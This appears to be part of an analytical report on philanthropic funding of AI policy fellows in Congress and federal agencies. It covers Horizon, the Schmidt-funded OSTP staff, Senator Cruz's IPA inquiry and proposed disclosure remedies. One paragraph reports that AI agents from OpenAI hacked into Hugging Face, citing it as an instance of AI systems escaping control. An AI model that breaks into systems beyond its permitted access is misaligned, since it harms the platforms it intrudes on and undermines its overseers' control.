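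Open Philanthropy has treated expertise in government as a form of influence. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in 2024 that without its AI grantees fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help and "policymakers would have been slower to act". The remark appears in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). He was describing grantees in general, not Horizon in particular, but he seems to care what they achieve. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it wrote of "a narrow window to implement technical and policy safeguards" for AI (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Horizon says it has no policy aims. That can be true even though its funder has them, if the funder expects that better-informed officials will tend to reach its conclusions unprompted.

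Horizon also says that it does not screen applicants for their beliefs. If true, this would rule out the charge that it deliberately selects fellows for their views. The class could still be lopsided, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for a fellowship in AI policy. Horizon's connections also mean that it will hear about some candidates sooner than others. Zwetsloot and a colleague who directs Horizon's programmes both came from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a prominent figure in effective altruism, the movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

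What fellows believe is largely unknown. A source close to Horizon who had met fellows socially told the Examiner that their opinions on effective altruism and export controls varied widely, but this is weak evidence from a sympathetic source. Essays in which some fellows publicly criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI and argue against heavy regulation are better evidence. They show that Horizon accepts some dissenters, but not how many. Outsiders cannot check the claim that Horizon's donors also span the political spectrum while most of the recent money arrives through donor-advised funds.

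Critics also asked about fellows who had worked for AI companies, such as the one in Blumenthal's office. Zwetsloot replied that former employees are not necessarily loyal to those companies, and that some are "quite critical" because of what they saw there.

### Present and distant harms

Critics in the October 2023 story also feared that the fellows' network would focus Washington on the long-term dangers of AI at the expense of more immediate rules to restrain technology companies. When the Chronicle raised this with Zwetsloot, he said that Horizon had always had a "hands-off relationship" with Open Philanthropy and that fellows and hosts set their own agendas. His examples of their work were auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and biotechnology research in Russia. One fellow had helped run the government's free COVID test programme.

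His examples show that not all fellows work on catastrophic risk, but he chose them himself. The funder clearly prioritises that risk. It has spent more than $580 million to build up research into AI's catastrophic risks. In a 2025 Associated Press interview carried by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Tuna said that bias and lost jobs deserve attention but that her organisation's "comparative advantage" lies elsewhere. Proving the critics' point would require evidence that an office with a fellow did less about bias or jobs than it would have done without one. Neither Lazzaro's account nor the Examiner's includes such a case.

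Events have also weakened the contrast between hypothetical and present harms. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that a number of its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A congressional aide working on AI systems escaping control in 2023 was addressing a hypothetical problem, but by late 2026 such an incident had already happened. Time spent on these incidents still leaves less for discrimination by hiring software, but the choice is now largely between two present harms.

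### The shortage of technical staff

Horizon's most persuasive argument is that Congress needs the help. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* that even in October 2026 no member of the House seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was the first to recruit such an aide directly, for the Congress that begins in 2027. In other offices, AI is one of several subjects an aide covers, and most of the technical knowledge comes from committee staff. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, the charity adviser Founders Pledge quotes Senator Cruz himself as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI.

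Other outside programmes fill only a little of the gap. In *Where They're Serving*, TechCongress announced 15 fellows across the House and Senate for 2026. Moran (2026) reports in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies employ roughly 350 lobbyists in all, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. A senator whose office has no technical staff has good reason to accept a fellow funded by a philanthropist, because the likely alternative is a company's lobbyist.

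It is not a reason for donors to go on paying indefinitely. The same article argues for bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice from 1974 until Congress closed it in 1995. Zwetsloot does not really disagree. He told the Chronicle that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves" and that the government needs permanent expertise of its own. Horizon plans for its fellows to become that permanent staff, and most of its alumni do stay in policy work. Once an office hires a former fellow, the public pays the salary and the donor no longer has financial influence over that person, although the donor's money will still have influenced who was available to hire.

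### Chip exports and Senator Banks's office

The dispute flared up again in late 2025 over limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Many effective altruists favour such limits because they worry about how China might use powerful AI. National security hawks favour them too.

In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act. It would have required chipmakers to offer their most advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Nvidia, a chipmaker with billions of dollars in Chinese sales at stake, lobbied hard against the bill and blamed it on people it called AI doomers. In November the Examiner reported on Banks's connection to Horizon. During the fellowship, Banks's office had also worked with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters raising concerns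 about Nvidia's relationship with China. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but it did not respond.

The Examiner had firmer evidence about two other fellows, because it came from profiles Horizon had published. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had supported export controls as part of her work. The other, a data scientist, had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both then received offers to stay in government. The profiles show that the fellows worked on a policy many in their funder's movement want, but not that either fellow brought the idea to the job. For a data scientist at the bureau, the subject would have been hard to avoid.

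The same doubt applies even more strongly to Banks. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes him as a leading China hawk, and a senator like that has his own reasons to restrict chip sales and to pick a fellow who can help. The fellow may have improved the drafting or had no part in it, but is much less likely to have persuaded him to be tough on China.

In April 2026 the Examiner applied the same argument to the Biden White House. Matheny, then a senior adviser there, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET on an IPA assignment, and Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip controls. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep controls of this kind. But the documents the Examiner obtained describe a reimbursed assignment, so no donor was funding the post, and the complaint is about where Buchanan had worked before.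 Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

Banks's bill passed the Senate, but its supporters failed to get it into the final defence package of 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026) reported. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the Trump administration built the bill's core principles into an export rule in January 2026, and in July Banks won a place in the Senate's next defence bill for a successor that would write the administration's restrictions into law.

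## How was the Schmidt case used against AI fellows, and does the comparison hold?

On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate commerce committee, sent almost identical letters to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Transportation Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked who was doing their work on AI. He suspected that wealthy outsiders were paying some of the people doing this work, and he cited Schmidt's money at OSTP and Moskovitz's support for AI fellows as two examples of the same practice.

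### How Cruz reached his conclusion

Cruz began with the agencies' workload. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told agencies to take more than 100 specific actions on AI. The following April, the White House announced that they had finished everything due within 180 days. But Cruz wrote that agencies had hired only 150 people into AI roles, and he asked who had done the rest of the work.

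The figure comes from the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), where it counts only people whom agencies hired directly in the five months to the end of March 2024. It excludes another 22 who came through federal talent programmes and everyone who already worked for the government and took on AI tasks. Much of the work suited existing staff. The selection of the order's requirements that GAO later checked included setting up a White House council, convening the agencies' AI officers and issuing guidance. The agencies did tell the task force that they needed over 350 more specialists than they planned to hire. That shortage is consistent with borrowing staff from outside, but equally consistent with overworking existing staff.

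Cruz acknowledged other explanations in his letters, writing that agencies would have had to hire more staff, pause other projects, give existing employees extra duties, or bring in fellows on IPA assignments. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, replaces the first three options with an ellipsis, so that agencies "would have had to . . . bring on AI fellows". This makes one of four options look like the only one. Axios' *Scoop* printed the same shortened quotation. The question about deadlines did not apply to the FTC, since Cruz conceded in a footnote in his letter to the FTC that the order only encouraged independent agencies to act and set them no deadlines.

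Cruz then guessed that agencies were using the IPA, and he worded this tentatively ("The answer may be"). He was right that they need not report assignees on detail to OPM. That gap in the data is a good reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence that agencies were using the IPA. Cruz also quoted the task force's advice that the president encourage wider use of the IPA and similar exchanges. This shows that the administration liked the programme, but not how much it had used it for the order.

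He described IPA staff as talent "at no cost", although the agency reimbursed the entire salary in nearly half the agreements GAO had read. Cruz wrote in his own letter to the NSF that the foundation had asked Congress for money to help support 1,630 IPA positions. That number looks too high, since it is three times what GAO counted at four agencies over five years. Even so, an agency that asks Congress to pay for its IPA staff isn't getting them free or hiding that it has them. Cruz's better complaint in the letter was that the budget request did not name the organisations they came from.

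Cruz wrote that Schmidt had been using the IPA "to fund his associates' placement" at OSTP. This conflates the dozen or more associates with the two employees whose salaries his venture had indirectly paid. The story also predated the AI order by 19 months, so it could show that a donor had used this route before, but not who worked on the order.

Relying on a March 2024 *New York Post* article, Cruz wrote that Moskovitz was paying, through the IPA, "his fellows" in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. This is the most relevant evidence in the letters, and it agrees with what is known of Horizon's placements, though Horizon chose and paid its own fellows. But Cruz did not say how many fellows there were or connect any of them to a task in the order. A handful of fellows could have influenced a policy, but they could not have done the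 large amount of work whose speed had made him suspicious.

He named three bodies but wrote only to the Commerce Department. He did not write to OSTP either, although the Schmidt case, which he cited as precedent, happened there. His committee's jurisdiction may explain why he left out the Defense Department and the National Security Council, but it covers science and technology research, so it is less likely to explain why he left out OSTP.

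### Was it "Big Tech" money?

Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy "from the inside", and the press release went further by raising the possibility of "Big Tech AI employees" in government. Neither document identifies a company that was paying an official's salary, and companies cannot lend staff under the IPA. Schmidt and Moskovitz made their fortunes at Google and Facebook but gave their own money, so "technology billionaires" would have been an accurate description. Schmidt was still a major shareholder in Google, while Moskovitz's known AI investment was in Anthropic, which competes with both Google and Facebook.

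The letters mention two officials with closer ties to AI companies. Paul Christiano, at the government's AI Safety Institute, had once led a team at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins, at the National Security Council, had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Cruz did not allege that anyone outside the government was still paying either man.

The label reflected a theory that large companies may welcome heavy regulation because they can afford to comply with it and small rivals often can't. This happens in some industries, but the Schmidt case is a poor example. Cruz associated Schmidt with too much regulation, presenting OSTP's work on discrimination by algorithms as the harmful result of outside influence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had instead complained that Schmidt's AI commission offered individuals too little protection. Neither critic could point to a decision that his money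 had changed.

### What became of the inquiry

Cruz's questions were better than the argument that preceded them. He asked each agency for a list of everyone on an IPA assignment or a similar arrangement, with a copy of each agreement. He also asked how many people the agency had hired for AI work, how many had added AI work to their other duties, and how many had moved to it full-time. Full answers would have tested all four of his explanations, but they would not have revealed who funded the home employers, because an IPA agreement need not include that information.

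The agencies had until 15 July to reply. None appears to have published a response, and all four had already failed to respond when committee staff approached them informally. Grassley had sent the FTC a similar request 18 months earlier, about fellows whom FAS paid. Like Grassley, Cruz belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer. Axios predicted that a Republican Senate victory that November might begin "a lengthy investigation".

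The Republicans won and Cruz became the committee's chairman, but there is no public sign that he resumed the inquiry. He continued to investigate AI nonprofits on other grounds. In late 2024, he asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* describes how, as chairman, he pursued the Future of Privacy Forum over its use of federal grants, a case in which the money went from the government to the nonprofit. The committee's *Part II of Shut Your App* (2025) and its other announcements from that autumn deal with government pressure on social media companies, alleged bias on Wikipedia and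 much else, but not with IPA staff. Cruz's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked about the subject in April 2026.

He may have lost interest because President Trump had revoked the AI order and the agencies now answered to a Republican. The change of administration should also have made the old agreements easier to get, but nobody has publicly confirmed or refuted his suspicion about the four agencies.

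### The two cases side by side

| Feature | Schmidt-linked staff | Horizon fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Where they worked | OSTP and other executive agencies | Congress, executive agencies and think tanks |
| Legal route | IPA or another hiring authority, through FAS | House and Senate rules in Congress; IPA or another authority in agencies |
| Known posts | Two salaries at OSTP; at least 24 FAS fellows across government, paid from a fund to which Schmidt contributed | More than a dozen in October 2023; more than 80 by January 2026 |
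| Funder's commercial interest | Several AI and data firms; shares in Google | A stake in Anthropic, which Moskovitz gave to his charity in 2025 |
| Funder's say over placements | Schmidt Futures denied having any, but an OSTP email named it as the funding source for one official | Horizon describes a "hands-off relationship", and no known document contradicts it |
| Disclosure | FAS named Schmidt Futures as a funder; its share of the fellows' pay is unknown | Horizon publishes profiles of fellows; most of its recent donors are anonymous |
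| Internal legal warnings | OSTP's general counsel objected | None known |

The Schmidt case fits Horizon's fellows in executive agencies quite well. In both cases, a donor with AI investments pays staff through a nonprofit, and the criminal conflict-of-interest law does not cover the donor's interests. Rachel Wallace's worry about staff who owed their positions to an investor applies almost equally to these fellows.

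The comparison mostly fails in Congress, where outside pay is normal. Cruz wrote only to agencies, which left out the fellows who worked for the senators drafting AI legislation. One fellow worked on Cruz's own committee, though perhaps for its Democratic majority. Horizon was also not a Biden administration project. More of its congressional fellows had gone to Republicans than to Democrats, and the Washington Examiner reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had taken Horizon fellows too.

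The evidence in the two cases also differs. Schmidt's critics had a government lawyer's objections from inside the office and an email linking his venture's money to a named official. Nobody has produced anything similar about Horizon. But Horizon's early dependence on one couple is much better documented than FAS's dependence on Schmidt, and Horizon's fellows were closer to drafting AI law than most of the people FAS placed. The Schmidt case is therefore more troubling for how an office treated its own ethics advice, while Horizon matters more for possible influence over legislation. We could infer very little about one case from proof of misconduct in the other.

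### Benjamin Buchanan's assignment

Benjamin Buchanan, whom Jason Matheny brought from Georgetown's CSET to the Biden White House, is a test case for the broader charge. Records that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and that the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

The remaining objection is to Buchanan's ties. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. An assignee normally expects to return to the home employer, and someone whose research centre depends on one donor has some reason not to displease that donor. This incentive is real, but it would exist no matter who paid his salary during the assignment. The link to Anthropic is weaker. Moskovitz invested in the company at about the time Buchanan entered the administration, but its letter urging the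 government to keep the chip controls dates from 2025, after the policy was in place. Many people with no stake in Anthropic also wanted to keep the controls, for national security reasons.

Buchanan answered that he had kept to the ethics rules, that Congress passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. He seems to be right about the use of the IPA, since a professor on a reimbursed assignment is close to the standard case. It is fair to ask whether Matheny should have recruited from the centre he had founded, but agencies usually find assignees through people they know. A rule strict enough to exclude Buchanan would also exclude many other academics whose centres depend on one large donor.

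### What the proposed remedies would have changed

GAO's proposal that OPM collect data on everyone who comes in on detail is probably the cheapest remedy. If the data had included the home employer and how costs were split, Cruz could have learned within a day how many assignees his four agencies had and who paid them, and nobody would have needed a records request to find out that Georgetown got its money back. The data would have revealed less in the Schmidt case, because any entry for Marc Aidinoff would have named FAS rather than Schmidt. Horizon's congressional fellows would not have appeared in the data.

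Schmidt's name would have been on the file only if the government had required FAS to declare its main funders. The August 2021 email shows that OSTP's staff already knew about him, so the requirement would have benefited Congress and the public. For Horizon, such a rule would have added little information in 2023 but a great deal in 2024, once donor-advised funds had become its main source of money. The rule would need careful drafting to cover cases like Buchanan's. His employer was Georgetown, and a donor who supplies nearly all of one centre's budget may supply only a small part of the university's. The House and Senate would also have to adopt the rule for their own fellows. Some donors who value their privacy would presumably stop giving.

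Tim Stretton objects that Horizon's fellows work on policies in which their funder has an interest. His objection implies a stricter remedy, which is to keep fellows from working on those subjects. At OSTP, this rule would have barred anyone funded by Schmidt from working on AI and probably on quantum computing. A chief of staff could hardly have done the job under such a rule, though Aidinoff's fellowship ended when he took that position. The rule would also have ended Horizon's AI fellowship as it then existed, because Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic until 2025 and nearly any AI law could affect the company. Congressional offices would have lost scarce technical help and relied more on lobbyists.

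A narrower bar could cover only contracts, grants and other decisions about particular companies in which the donor has invested. This would treat donors roughly as section 208 already treats employers. A fellow paid with Schmidt's money, for example, could not have handled a contract for Rebellion Defense but could still have advised on AI research. That seems a reasonable minimum, but it would not satisfy critics who worry about AI policy as a whole.

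Another remedy is a pooled fund whose donors have no say over who gets the money. Schmidt Futures maintained that FAS already ran one, and the email about funding "for Marc" is the main reason to doubt it. If a written rule had banned earmarking, OSTP's lawyers would have had grounds to ask whether the email showed a breach or was carelessly worded. Horizon already selects its own fellows, so a limit on each donor's share of its funding would matter more. Horizon would have far exceeded a limit of, say, 25 per cent in its first two years, when at least 73 per cent of its recorded revenue came from Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations. But nobody outside could enforce a limit while donor-advised funds conceal the givers, so this remedy depends on disclosure too.

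The government could also employ more experts. Two full-year salaries of $150,000 would have taken 6 per cent of OSTP's $5 million budget, so the office could probably have done without Schmidt's money. But paying all 140 of its people that much would have cost $21 million. Across the executive branch, Biden's hiring drive let agencies hire AI specialists without the usual ranking of candidates, but mass dismissals followed in 2025. GovExec (2026) reported that Democrats at a House hearing in January 2026 questioned OSTP's director about the technical workforce that Trump's own AI plan would require.

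The main proposal for Congress is to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to do so on 29 October 2026, according to *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which had paid the fellows in the Schmidt case, endorsed the bill the same day. *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes an office that would answer urgent questions and carry out longer studies.

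The new office would serve only Congress, so it would have changed nothing at OSTP. It might have reduced demand for Horizon's fellows, but not by much, because a fellow works on one senator's priorities every day and the office would answer to all 535 members. The bill provides no money. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) had asked for $6 million to restart the old office, after an earlier sum passed in committee but was left out of the final law. The $6 million would pay for about 40 people at $147,000 each, which is what Horizon will spend on a fellow's salary and benefits in 2027, with nothing left for other costs.

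Similar bills have failed before, and this one will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. The bill would also still allow borrowed staff. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the office could take scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. If the office did not pay them, AI companies could end up paying the people who advise Congress on AI.
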